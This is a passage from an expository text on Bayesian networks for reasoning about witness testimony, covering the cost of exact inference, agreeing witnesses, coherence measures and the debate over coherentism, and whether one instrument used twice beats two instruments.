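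Tables with certain outcomes produce another kind of independence that the graph doesn't show. Suppose a press office prints exactly what is in a laboratory's file, and two journalists read the printout. The graph is FILE → PRINT, with arrows from PRINT to REP1 and REP2. According to d-separation, the journalists' reports are still dependent for someone who has read the file but not the printout. But that person already knows what the printout contains, so the reports are independent. Pearl and colleagues give a stricter test, D-separation with a capital D, which also blocks a path at any node whose value the known variables determine. Using it requires specifying which nodes those are.

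### The cost of an exact answer

Exact inference uses a network's tables to calculate the probability of a hypothesis given the observed reports, without approximation. The direct method, illustrated earlier by the table of four situations, is to list every combination, multiply the entries for each one and add up the products. The amount of calculation doubles with each unobserved yes/no variable. For example, a claim that has passed through thirty people, each of whom may garble it, has more than a billion possible histories.

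Good algorithms avoid the list by adding up over one variable at a time. For the thirty people, they work out how likely the second person is to have passed on a "yes", use that to work out the same for the third, and so on. This takes four multiplications per person, or about 120 in all. Pearl's message passing extends the idea to any network in which at most one path joins each pair of nodes, provided that no node has too many parents. For other networks, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's junction tree method, the core of the 1999 book, groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes messages between them. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. Treewidth, a measure of how tangled a graph is, is one less than the size of the largest cluster when the grouping keeps that cluster as small as possible.

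Dependence between sources tends to create more than one path between nodes in the network. Two independent witnesses to one event form a simple fork, but if a shared background also affects their reliability, a second path connects their reports.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general. A method that handled every network quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the network's size, would also solve every problem in the class NP quickly, and few computer scientists believe that any method can. The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Cooper gave each letter a node that is true with probability 1/2 and each clause a node that is true exactly when its letters satisfy it. He then added nodes that combine the clauses two at a time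 into a final node, which is true only if all of them are. The probability that the final node is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause, so it is above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating such probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard too.

In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag made a sharper claim, that inference can be fast only on networks of low treewidth. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, so the claim has lost its support. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Cooper's theorem doesn't rely on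 the hypothesis and still stands.

The networks in the following cases have at most a few dozen variables, so none of this is an obstacle for them. Programs such as Hugin, GeNIe, Netica and AgenaRisk solve networks of that size immediately, and the smaller ones can be solved by hand.

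## Independent witnesses who agree

Three people live at different points along a river. An investigator asks each of them separately whether the factory upstream discharged waste last night, and each says yes. They have not spoken to one another. Before asking, the investigator gave the claim, H, a probability of 0.1. As with the single official earlier, each witness has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness says "yes" half the time whatever happened (r = 0.5 and a = 0.5). Each witness has a separate reliability variable:

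```
REL1     REL2     REL3
  ↓        ↓        ↓
REP1     REP2     REP3
    ↖      ↑      ↗
           H
```

Each reliability variable's only arrow goes into its own report, so the only path between REP1 and REP2 is the fork REP1 ← H → REP2. Knowing H blocks this path, so the reports are independent given H, and the investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios. As before, a "yes" is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false (0.75 against 0.25), so each "yes" triples the odds of H.

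| "Yes" reports | Odds of H | Probability of H | Probability that the first witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

From the first report on, the last column is two thirds of the one before it because, as with the single official, a witness who has said "yes" is reliable with probability 2/3 if H is true and 0 if H is false. Trust in the first witness therefore rises and falls with the probability of H.

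Trust in each witness falls at first because a reliable witness is unlikely to say "yes" to a claim with a prior of 0.1. It recovers as the other witnesses' reports make the claim more probable. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, so we can treat the first witness's report as the last. With three witnesses, the other two have already raised the probability of H to 0.5, which equals a, so the first witness's "yes" leaves trust at its starting value. With a fourth witness, that "yes" is more likely to come from a reliable person than from a guesser, and trust ends above its starting value. It can never exceed 2/3, even if a camera recorded the discharge, because a guesser would have been right half the time.

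If the third witness says "no" instead, the odds are divided by 3 and the probability of H drops back to 0.25, as if only one person had spoken. When a is 1/2, only the difference between the number of "yes" and "no" reports matters. A split of 10 to 0 then supports H exactly as much as a split of 1,010 to 1,000, though Haenni and Hartmann remark that these seem to be different situations. For any other value of a, the total number of reports also matters.

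In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, the philosopher Lydia McGrew (2025) says of the recovery that agreement can "give back" credibility. McGrew objects, however, to a variable that makes a witness either perfect or a pure guesser, because the probability of perfect reliability should be close to zero and most imperfect witnesses do better than guessing. McGrew tracks the probability that the witness has told the truth on this occasion, which starts at 0.75 for the river witnesses. After a "yes" it equals the probability of H, since the witness told the truth exactly if the factory discharged waste. It is therefore 0.25 after one report, 0.50 after two and 0.75 after three, so it too returns to its starting value. The objection matters more when the same witness speaks again, because the two models then disagree about how much we learned from the earlier answer.

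### Agreement on something unlikely

The river witnesses had only two possible answers, but agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a crime has k equally likely suspects, and an unreliable witness names one of them at random, so that a and the prior probability of any suspect are both 1/k. Suppose also that two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.5, name the same person.

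| Suspects | Probability of guilt after one witness | After two witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

A longer list of suspects makes us less sure of a single witness's accusation, but more sure when two independent witnesses name the same person, because two guessers will rarely pick the same name out of a hundred. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. It depends on unreliable witnesses spreading their guesses evenly. If one suspect has a well-known criminal record, two guessers may well pick the same innocent person.

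An improbable claim does not always reduce trust in the witness. In McGrew's example, an announcer who tells the truth with probability 0.75 says that ticket 1 has won a fair lottery of 100 tickets. Any other announcement would have been equally improbable, so the probability that the announcer is truthful stays at 0.75, while the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 0.01 to 0.75. If a second, independent announcer of the same quality names ticket 2, the probability of having won is about 0.43 for each of the two tickets. If the second announcer also names ticket 1, the probability that it won rises to 0.999. McGrew contrasts this with someone who reports having met a neighbour out walking an elephant. That report does reduce trust, because it is improbable compared with the other things the speaker might have said.

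### The same witnesses without a prior

An investigator who has no idea how often the factory discharges waste may not want to supply a prior. Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to standard probability that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets the investigator assign weight to "either H or not H, I can't tell which". Haenni and Hartmann apply it to witnesses of this kind.

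Before the first witness answers, the witness may be reliable (0.5), a guesser who will say "yes" (0.25), or a guesser who will say "no" (0.25). A "yes" rules out the last possibility. Rescaling the other two gives a probability of 2/3 that the witness is reliable, in which case the report proves H, and 1/3 that the witness is guessing, in which case the report has no bearing on H. The theory defines the degree of support for H as the probability that the evidence proves H, here 2/3. The degree of possibility is one minus the support for "not H", here 1 because no witness has spoken against H.

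With n agreeing witnesses, the evidence fails to prove H only if all of them were guessing, so support is 1 − (1/3)ⁿ. That is 0.67, 0.89 and 0.96 after one, two and three reports, while possibility stays at 1. If an investigator adds the prior of 0.1 with full confidence, support and possibility both become 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, exactly as in the Bayesian network. Haenni and Hartmann also allow partial confidence in the prior. At 50% confidence, support is 0.55 and possibility 0.79 after one report, and they are 0.94 and 0.97 after three.

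The whole difference between 0.96 and 0.75 comes from the prior. Three such witnesses would give the same support of 0.96 to a routine discharge and to a sea monster in the river, so the support figure is a poor guide to belief for anyone who knows that the claim is unlikely. Haenni and Hartmann also assume throughout that the sources are independent, and leave dependent ones to later work.

### Different reports that fit together

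Witnesses seldom say exactly the same thing. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry in which one source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports concern different facts, but they fit together, which seems to make the whole story more believable.

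That requires two kinds of independence. The sources must not have conferred, and each must have observed the fact it reports. If all three saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it, the fit is worth nothing. Write F1, F2 and F3 for the facts:

```
 F1  →  F2  →  F3
  ↓      ↓      ↓
REP1   REP2   REP3
```

F1 may also have an arrow to F3, and the facts can depend on each other in any way, as long as each report has a single parent, the fact it describes. Every path out of REP1 goes through F1, and F1 is never a collider on such a path, so F1 screens off REP1 from all the other facts and reports.

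Let p be the probability that a source reports a fact that is true and q the probability that it reports one that is false. Assume that p and q are the same for every source and that p is greater than q. Let x = q/p, so x is near 0 for an excellent source and 1 for a useless one. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n facts are false, so a₀ is the prior probability that all are true. (These weights are unrelated to the randomisation parameter a.) We can then derive the formula for the whole story in four steps.

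1. If all n facts are true, the probability of receiving all n reports is p × p × … × p = pⁿ, because the reports are independent given the facts.
2. If exactly i of the facts are false, i of those factors become q, and the probability is qⁱpⁿ⁻ⁱ. It does not matter which facts are false.
3. The total probability of the reports is therefore a₀pⁿ + a₁qpⁿ⁻¹ + a₂q²pⁿ⁻² + … + aₙqⁿ.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that all the facts are true is the first term divided by this total. Dividing top and bottom by pⁿ gives

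P(all n true | all n reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

The three river witnesses are a special case because they all report the same claim. Either all three reports are true (a₀ = 0.1) or all three are false (a₃ = 0.9). With x = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, the formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/27) = 0.75, as before.

If three witnesses of this quality report three unrelated claims, each with a prior of 1/2, the weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the probability that all three claims are true is 0.42. If all three report a single claim with a prior of 1/8, the probability that it is true is 0.79. The prior probability of the whole story and the quality of the witnesses are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the claims are related. A false story made of unrelated claims can easily contain just one false claim, so one mistaken witness is enough to produce it,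 whereas all three witnesses must be mistaken to agree on a single false claim.

Bovens and Hartmann use this comparison to score coherence, the degree to which a set of claims fits together. They divide the probability of the story by the probability it would have had if all the witnesses had reported a single claim with the same prior a₀. The unrelated set scores 0.42 / 0.79 = 0.53, and perfect agreement scores 1.

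They test it on a challenge from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who contrasted "all ravens are black, this bird is a raven, this bird is black" with three sentences about a chair, electrons and the day of the week. Suppose an amateur birdwatcher gives a probability of 1/4 each to all ravens being black, this bird being a raven, and a non-raven being black. If some ravens are not black, the birdwatcher thinks a raven has a 1 in 10 chance of being black. For x = 1/3, the raven sentences score 0.65, and three unrelated sentences with priors of 1/4 score 0.42. The raven sentences score higher for every value of x.

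The formula also gives a reply to an argument that Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made in 1994. They argued that coherence can't be a guide to truth, because adding a claim that explains the others can make a story more coherent but also gives it more ways to be false. Suppose that of every hundred pets, 49 are birds that fly, 49 are ground-dwelling animals other than birds, one is a penguin and one is a bat. Two witnesses of the usual quality say that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety can't fly. The weights for both, one and neither of these claims being true are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and the probability that both witnesses are right is only 0.03. A third witness then says that Tweety is a penguin. Every likely alternative now requires two mistakes instead of one, and the probability that all three witnesses are right is 0.08. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson pointed out in 2002 that Klein and Warfield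 had compared the probabilities of the claims without taking into account that witnesses had reported them.

### Can agreement create credibility?

Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and that none of them need to be credible by themselves. It is appealing because it offers a reply to the sceptic who doubts our senses, memories and informants all at once. If many doubtful sources agree on one coherent picture of the world, their agreement may itself be a reason to believe that picture.

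Both sides of the modern debate have used witnesses as their model. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, because false witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood. But he insisted that each report must start with some slight credibility. BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

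Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that BonJour's claim is false when translated into probabilities in the most natural way. Ted Poston sets out the argument in *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021). Let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that H is true, and let the prior probability of H be neither 0 nor 1.

1. Neither report alone has any credibility, so P(H | E₁) = P(H) and P(H | E₂) = P(H).
2. Since E₁ leaves the odds of H unchanged, its likelihood ratio is 1. In other words, the witness is as likely to assert H when it is false as when it is true. The same holds for E₂.
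3. The reports are independent given H, so the likelihood ratio of the two together is 1 × 1 = 1.
4. Therefore P(H | E₁, E₂) = P(H).

The same is true of a thousand witnesses. In the formula for whole stories, x is 1, so the answer is always a₀, however well the claims fit together.

Agreement can't help someone whose belief does not move at all after one report, because that person must be certain that the witness is guessing. Olsson showed this in 2002 with a model like the one with suspects, in which a witness is either reliable or names someone at random. If the chance of reliability is r and each suspect's prior is h, one accusation makes the accused's probability r + (1 − r)h, which equals h only if r is zero. The result rules out the coherentist reply that we start with no idea whether the witnesses are reliable and find out from their agreement.

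When r is small but positive, how much agreement adds also depends on what we know about the sources. Bovens and Olsson (2000) used Bayesian networks to separate several things a coherentist might mean by sources of "dubious quality". We might know that the sources are no better than chance, know that they are somewhat better than chance, or not know whether they are fully reliable. In the last case, learning about one source may or may not teach us something about the others. Bovens and Olsson concluded that whether the coherentist's argument succeeds depends on which of these is meant.

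The table shows how much depends on the link between sources. It assumes ten suspects and a 0.01 chance that a witness is reliable. The middle column treats each witness's reliability as independent of the others'. In the right-hand column, the witnesses are either all reliable or all guessing.

| Agreeing witnesses | Separate reliabilities | One shared reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
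| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

When the witnesses share the same reliability, four matching accusations suggest that the group is reliable, because guessers would be very unlikely to agree. This is BonJour's intuition that truth-telling becomes the only available explanation of the agreement. This inference requires a path between the reports through the shared reliability, so the reports are no longer independent given H alone. It also requires the first report to raise the probability a little, here from 0.10 to 0.109. Agreement can multiply a very small amount of initial credibility, as Lewis thought, but that amount can't be zero.

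### Which premise coherentists reject

Huemer later came to think that the 1997 proof did not refute coherentism, and his *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) questions two of the proof's premises.

The assumption that witnesses are independent given H was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but a weaker condition does that too. Once the first witness has asserted H, the second need only be more likely to concur if H is true than if it is false. Under this condition, two reports can be evidence together even if each is worthless alone. For example, suppose that each of two witnesses says "yes" half the time whether or not H is true, and that their answers always match if H is true and always differ if it is false. Then a single "yes" tells us nothing about H, but two together prove it.

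But two refusals to assert H would also prove it. Huemer showed that some version of this result follows whenever the three conditions hold. Huemer found this unacceptable, and so also changed the premise that a single report has no credibility. On the new reading, a report leaves the probability of H unchanged if the other witness does *not* back it up: P(H | E₁, not E₂) = P(H). Agreement can then raise the probability of H without refusals to assert H also raising it.

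With this revision, the coherentist ends up meeting Lewis's condition that each report has some credibility. If E₁ without E₂ is equally likely whether or not H is true, and E₁ with E₂ is likelier when H is true, then E₁ must be likelier overall when H is true. Someone who has heard only the first witness therefore already has some evidence for H. The coherentist can say that this evidence is only the expectation of future agreement, but the condition is met either way. Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

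Poston accepts the proof but rejects the lesson usually drawn from it. One night Poston saw an odd shadow in a child's bedroom. A day later a two-year-old said something like "snake", and some days after that a six-year-old said "Oh, it's a snake" while playing. Poston took neither of the first two events seriously until the third, when all three looked like signs of the same thing, and a search turned up a snake. On Poston's account, the earlier events had no evidential value for the person at the time, and their coherence changed that. The premise that the reports have no credibility describes someone's beliefs at one moment, and new information can overturn it.

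In probabilistic terms, this means starting out certain that the reports are noise and then becoming less than certain, which ordinary Bayesian updating never allows. Poston therefore adopts a rule from Christopher Meacham that lets people return to their underlying standards of evidence and start again. Poston's comparison is with someone who takes it for granted that a coin is fair, then sees 723 heads in 1,000 tosses and should reconsider. But the example could equally be a reason never to be completely certain that a coin is fair. With even a slight doubt, every head is a little evidence of bias. On that view, the shadow in the bedroom was slight evidence of a snake all along. Poston replies that the shadow could have slightly raised a rational person's confidence that there was a snake, but did not have to.

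William Roche argued in 2010 for a more modest reading of BonJour that avoids the proof. On this reading, a witness without credibility is one whose report leaves the claim at a probability of 0.5, not one whose report changes nothing. The river witnesses come close to this. After one report, the discharge is still more likely not to have happened, after two it is as likely as not, and after three it is probable. Agreement can make us believe what we would not have believed from any one witness. Whether that is enough for coherentism depends on whether its defenders need to answer a sceptic who gives our sources no credit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Olsson doubts that BonJour meant anything so modest.

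### Does more coherence mean more probability?

A weaker form of coherentism grants every source some credibility and says that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two stories is more probable. Testing this requires a measure of coherence, and philosophers have proposed many. One, the overlap measure, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the claims were unrelated. They rank even simple cases differently. If two witnesses both name John out of ten equally likely suspects, and two others both say "John, Paul or Mary", the overlap measure gives each pair the maximum of 1, while Shogenji's gives 10 to the first pair and 3.3 to the second. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin 2023) proposes another measure, which gives up two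 principles that earlier authors had taken as obvious.

Bovens and Hartmann found an argument that applies to all such measures at once. Take two stories of three claims each, with the following weights. (The numbers here are chosen for simplicity.)

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability if x = 0.1 | Probability if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.296 |
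| Story B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.308 |

Both stories have the same prior, 0.1, and in each column the witnesses are equally good. With good witnesses (x = 0.1), two are rarely wrong at once, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, and A is safer. With poor witnesses (x = 0.5), two are often wrong at once, so A's high probability of having two false claims counts against it. The stories tie for witnesses like those on the river, with x = 1/3.

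A measure of coherence that depends only on the content of the stories ranks A and B the same way however good the witnesses are. But given the reports, B is more probable than A if the witnesses are poor, and A is more probable if they are good, so no such measure always agrees with probability. The example needs at least three claims, because when two pairs of claims have the same prior, the pair less likely to contain exactly one false claim is always more probable given the reports.

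Bovens and Hartmann still see a use for coherence, but they count one story as more coherent than another only if its score is at least as high for every x between 0 and 1. Otherwise they leave the two unranked. They illustrate this with a search for a corpse in Tokyo, on a map divided into equal squares, say 100 of them. If one witness indicates squares 50 to 60 and another 51 to 61, their reports are clearly more coherent than if they indicate 41 to 60 and 51 to 70. A third pair of reports, 39 to 61 and 50 to 72, is harder to compare with the second. The overlap is 12 squares instead of 10, but the area that only one witness indicates is 22 squares instead of 20. The second pair scores slightly higher for x = 0.5 and the third for x = 0.1, so Bovens and Hartmann say there is no fact about which is more coherent.

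When Bovens and Hartmann's criterion ranks two stories with the same prior and equally good witnesses, the more coherent one is always at least as probable. They take this to show that the coherence of our picture of the world is a reason to believe it, though perhaps not a sufficient one. But Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven found pairs of stories that the criterion fails to rank, although one seems plainly more coherent. In *Coherence and the Role of Specificity* (2005), Bovens and Hartmann accepted this and compared their criterion to a standard test for income inequality that also ranks only some pairs.

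Olsson's impossibility theorem (2005) needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Olsson varies the claim's prior and the chance r that the witnesses are reliable. In the earlier suspects example, with r = 0.5, agreement on one of ten suspects makes the claim more probable (0.93) than agreement on one of two does (0.90). With r = 0.1, the order reverses, to 0.33 against 0.60. Any coherence measure that gives these two cases different scores will give the higher score to the less probable claim for some value of r. This argument seems weaker than Bovens and Hartmann's, because the claims have different priors, and a coherentist can fairly say that other things are not equal.

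Huemer makes a similar complaint about Bovens and Hartmann. Their two stories have the same prior, but the individual claims in them do not. The expected number of true claims is 1.2 in Story A and 1.0 in Story B. Huemer proposes also holding the prior of every claim fixed, and says that the theorem then no longer holds. This is right for stories of three claims. If the priors of the whole story and of every claim are fixed, the weights of two stories can differ only by some amount d on "one false", −2d on "two false" and d on "all false". The denominators in the formula then differ by d × x(1 − x)², which has the same sign for every x, so the order of the two stories never reverses.

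The problem returns with four claims. Suppose one story has weights (0.1, 0.05, 0.35, 0.1, 0.4) and another has weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.45, 0.25), with each weight spread evenly over the combinations it covers. Every claim in both stories then has a prior of 0.3375. The first story is more probable at x = 0.1, by 0.92 to 0.90, but the second is more probable at x = 0.6, by 0.307 to 0.304. Although the reversal is tiny, it is enough to rule out a measure that always agrees with probability.

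Huemer also criticizes the assumption that coherence depends only on content. Two witnesses who each assert a claim once support it in a way that one witness asserting it twice does not, even though the content is the same. Gregory Wheeler questions this assumption too, and questions even more the assumption that reports are independent given the facts. He suggests asking whether coherence is a sign of reliable sources rather than true claims. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that some coherence measures track reliability in a standard case, but Schubert then proved that no measure does so in general. Lydia McGrew would set aside the coherence of the claims and ask whether the pieces of evidence jointly support some hypothesis. Poston, in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), examines Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, which is based on explanation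 and does not use probabilities.

In *Coherence as a heuristic*, Staffan Angere (2008) instead treats a coherence score as only a rule of thumb for people who do not know all the probabilities. In Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent of two stories was usually also the more probable, for almost every established measure of coherence. Anyone who knows the weights and the quality of the witnesses can put them into the formula and does not need a score.

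## One instrument used twice, or two instruments used once

In the example with ten suspects, two matching accusations were more convincing when the witnesses shared one reliability (0.18) than when each had a separate one (0.12). This is surprising, because people usually prefer independent sources. Scientists face the same choice when they check a result, since they can reuse one instrument or use a second.

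Suppose an inspector's electronic probe detects a solvent in the river. H is now the hypothesis that the factory upstream has discharged waste. The inspector can take a second reading with the same probe or with one of another make. If the second reading is also positive, which choice should raise the probability of H more?

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, so a result from a new probe adds more than another result from the old one. The philosopher John Earman called the thesis a "truism of scientific methodology" (quoted in Landes 2020, *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*). The usual Bayesian argument is that repeating an old test makes each new result less surprising, so each adds less support. But Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence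 Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that the thesis can fail when instruments are not fully reliable, and their later paper on unreliable instruments works out when it does.

### The two graphs and the condition

For now, assume that the solvent is in the river exactly if the factory has discharged waste. With one probe, a single reliability variable has arrows to both readings:

```
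       H
     ↙   ↘
 REP1     REP2
     ↖   ↗
      REL
```

With two probes, each reading has its own:

```
             H
           ↙   ↘
REL1 → REP1     REP2 ← REL2
```

The two-probe graph has the same form as the graph for independent witnesses. In the one-probe graph, the two readings remain dependent even given H, because the path REP1 ← REL → REP2 stays open until we know whether the probe works.

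Bovens and Hartmann use the same tables as for the single official. An unreliable probe reads positive at random with probability a, independently on each use. Every probe has the same r and a, to keep other things equal.

Two positive readings can come about in two ways. In the first, every probe is unreliable and both readings are positive by chance. The probability of this, F, is the same whether H is true or false. In the second, at least one probe is reliable, which is possible only if H is true. Let T be the probability, given H, of getting two positive readings in this second way. The likelihood ratio of the two readings is then (T + F)/F, or 1 + T/F, so the better choice is the one with the larger T/F.

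1. With one probe, T = r and F = (1 − r)a².
2. With two probes, both may be reliable, or one may be reliable while the other reads positive by chance. So T = r² + 2r(1 − r)a, and F = (1 − r)²a².
3. Replacing one probe by two therefore multiplies T by r + 2(1 − r)a and F by 1 − r.
4. T/F goes up exactly if r + 2(1 − r)a > 1 − r.
5. Moving everything to one side gives

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

The product (1 − a)(1 − r) is the prior probability that a probe is unreliable and gives a negative reading. Using two probes once each is better if this is below one half, and using one probe twice is better if it is above. The prior probability of H, which is 0.5 in the examples below, does not affect which is better.

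| | T | F | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1, a = 0.2, one probe | 0.100 | 0.0360 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| r = 0.1, a = 0.2, two probes | 0.046 | 0.0324 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| r = 0.5, a = 0.5, one probe | 0.500 | 0.1250 | 5 | 0.83 |
| r = 0.5, a = 0.5, two probes | 0.500 | 0.0625 | 9 | 0.90 |

Two effects work against each other. Using a second probe makes a double fluke less likely, because the second may be reliable even if the first is not. This halves F when half of all probes are reliable, but hardly reduces it when only one in ten is. However, a second reading from the same probe also tests that probe. If unreliable probes seldom read positive, two positives in a row suggest that this one is reliable. With r = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the probability that the probe is reliable rises from 0.10 to 0.22 after one positive reading and to 0.58 after two. If the second positive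 comes from a new probe instead, the probability that the first is reliable reaches only 0.25.

So one probe is better only when we have little trust in the probes and expect unreliable ones to read negative. If either r or a is at least 0.5, two probes are better.

These numbers are also a counterexample to the argument from surprise. After the first positive reading, the inspector should give a second one a probability of 0.37 if it comes from the same probe and 0.24 if it comes from a new probe. A positive reading from the new probe is more surprising, but it supports H less. Surprise would be a good guide to support if a true hypothesis guaranteed a positive reading, but a probe that reads at random can miss the solvent.

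In longer runs of positive readings, a single probe can come to support H more than a series of new probes. Each further positive reading from the same probe eventually multiplies the odds of H by about 1/a, whereas each one from a new probe multiplies them by 1 + r/((1 − r)a). With r = 0.3 and a = 0.5, these factors are 2 and 1.86. With these values, new probes give more support for runs of two to eleven positive readings, and the single probe gives more from the twelfth on. By then both probabilities are above 0.999, so the difference has no practical importance.

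### When a second positive reading lowers belief

The solvent is usually only a sign of a discharge, because the factory may discharge waste that contains none and some solvent may reach the river from elsewhere. The graph therefore needs the variable CON again, here the presence of the solvent, between H and the readings. As before, p is the probability of CON if H is true. The probability of CON if H is false is q, which is less than p.

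The condition above stays the same when the readings are of the same solvent. H affects the readings only through CON, so whichever pair of readings is stronger evidence for the solvent is also stronger evidence for H. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive reading of the same solvent always raises the probability of H, whether it comes from the old probe or a new one.

They then let the second reading test a different consequence, such as a second solvent that the factory uses:

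```
REP1 ← CON1 ← H → CON2 → REP2
   ↖                     ↗
     ←←←←←  REL  →→→→→
```

Suppose a discharge contains any given solvent with probability 0.2, while a river without a discharge contains it with probability 0.01. Let r, a and the prior of H all be 0.5. A positive reading for one solvent raises the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.58. A positive reading for a second solvent from the same probe then lowers it to 0.54.

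The explanation lies in the probe. Even after a discharge, it is unlikely that both solvents are present, whereas an unreliable probe reads positive half the time. The probability that the probe is reliable therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.17 after the first reading and to 0.07 after the second. The loss of trust in the first reading outweighs the support from the second. In general, the second positive reading raises the probability of H exactly if

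pqr + a(1 − r)(p + q − a) > 0

So a fall requires a to exceed p + q. It is most likely when the probe is probably unreliable, an unreliable probe usually reads positive, and the consequences are rare even if the hypothesis is true.

With a new probe for the second solvent, the probability of H always rises, here to 0.65. But even with two solvents, one probe sometimes gives more support than two. When r and a are both 0.5, one probe gives more support if p × q is more than 0.25, as it is when the solvents are present in 90% of rivers with a discharge and 40% of those without. The probability of H is then 0.72 with one probe and 0.71 with two. Because the solvents are so common, a working probe would often give two positive readings, so getting them makes the probe more credible.

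### Fresh errors or a fixed bias

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable instruments in science rarely give random results. For example, an economist might use the correlation between the length of unemployment benefits and the unemployment rate as evidence that long benefits cause unemployment. The correlation may be misleading, perhaps because a third factor affects both. If the economist runs the same command on the same data again, the result will be the same. This repeated result is not evidence that the method is sound, although it would be in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

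Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which reported in 2011 that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Getting the same answer again with exactly the same equipment probably would not have convinced physicists, because they suspected a hidden systematic error. The cause did turn out to be in OPERA's equipment. A second team, ICARUS, could better settle the matter because it had a different detector, although it used the same neutrino beam.

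Claveau therefore gives the reliability variable three values: reliable, biased towards positive readings, and biased towards negative ones. A biased probe always gives the reading it is biased towards. The parameter a becomes the probability that an unreliable probe has the positive bias. The probability of one positive reading is unchanged, as is the probability of two from separate probes. When both readings come from the same probe, a single positive bias is enough to make both positive. F therefore becomes (1 − r)a instead of (1 − r)a², and the likelihood ratio is the same as for a single reading.

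The second reading from the same probe therefore adds no information, because it could not have differed from the first. Two probes are better whenever r is above zero, so the variety-of-evidence thesis holds without exception in this comparison. With r = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the probability of H is 0.61 after one or two readings from the same probe, and 0.71 after readings from two probes.

Real instruments can fall anywhere between these models. A contaminated probe may read positive nearly every time, and a loose wire may produce errors that come and go. Let m be the probability that an unreliable probe that has read positive once will do so again. Bovens and Hartmann set m equal to a, and Claveau sets it to 1. With one probe, F is (1 − r)a × m, and by the same steps as before, two probes are better exactly if

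m > s / (r + 2s), where s = (1 − r)a

The right-hand side is always less than one half. So if an unreliable probe has at least a 50% chance of repeating a positive reading, two probes are better whatever r and a are. For r = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.39. Claveau's conclusion therefore holds under weaker assumptions than the extreme one behind it. Bovens and Hartmann's exception still requires unreliable instruments whose errors change from one use to the next.

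Neither model covers a clock that runs slow by a known amount. Anyone who knows the error can correct the clock's readings, but both models assume that a reading from an instrument known to be unreliable is no evidence. Claveau therefore leaves such instruments aside.

### Testing the probe instead of the river

The inspector could also use the probe on a sample whose contents are already known. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this strategy, called calibration, with a dating technique that archaeologists test on objects with dates carved into them. The known sample has no connection with the factory, so the graph needs only one more node, CAL, for the extra reading, with an arrow from REL. The path CAL ← REL → REP ← H has a collider at REP, so the calibration result is relevant to H only after the inspector has a reading from the river.

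The best choice of sample depends on the kind of error. With r = 0.1 and a = 0.2 again, a positive reading from the probe in the river makes the probability of H 0.61.

| Calibration result | Random errors | Fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on a sample known to contain the solvent | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Negative on a sample known to be clean | 0.63 | 1 |

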